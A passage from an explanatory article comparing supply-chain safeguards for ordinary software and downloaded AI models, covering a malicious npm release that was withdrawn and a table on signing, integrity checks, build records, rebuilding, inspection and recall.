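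Software is also easier to fix after something goes wrong, because a registry can withdraw a bad version and replace it. Most of Miasma's malicious versions were gone from npm within hours, and new installations got the last good release instead. Developers still had to search their own machines for copies they had already installed.

| | Ordinary software | Downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Signatures are routine in some places, such as Maven Central and Linux distributions, and rare in others | NVIDIA and IBM sign models; most users rely on the name of a hub account |
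| Integrity | Package managers often check files automatically | Users usually have to compare hashes or run a checking tool themselves |
| Build record | SLSA records are available on npm and elsewhere, but an attacker inside the release process can get valid ones | Signed training records exist mainly in research, for models of up to about 2 billion weights |
| Rebuilding | Debian's developers can rebuild over 96% of their packages exactly | Outsiders can replay Open-1B's training one step at a time; for OLMo and Apertus they can expect only a similar model |
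| Inspection | Programmers can read the source code, or decompile the program if they don't have it | Nobody can read the weights; anyone can search the training data if the developer publishes them |
| Recall | A registry can remove a bad version and offer a good one, but installed copies remain | A hub can remove a file, but downloaded copies keep working and their owners may never hear of the problem |
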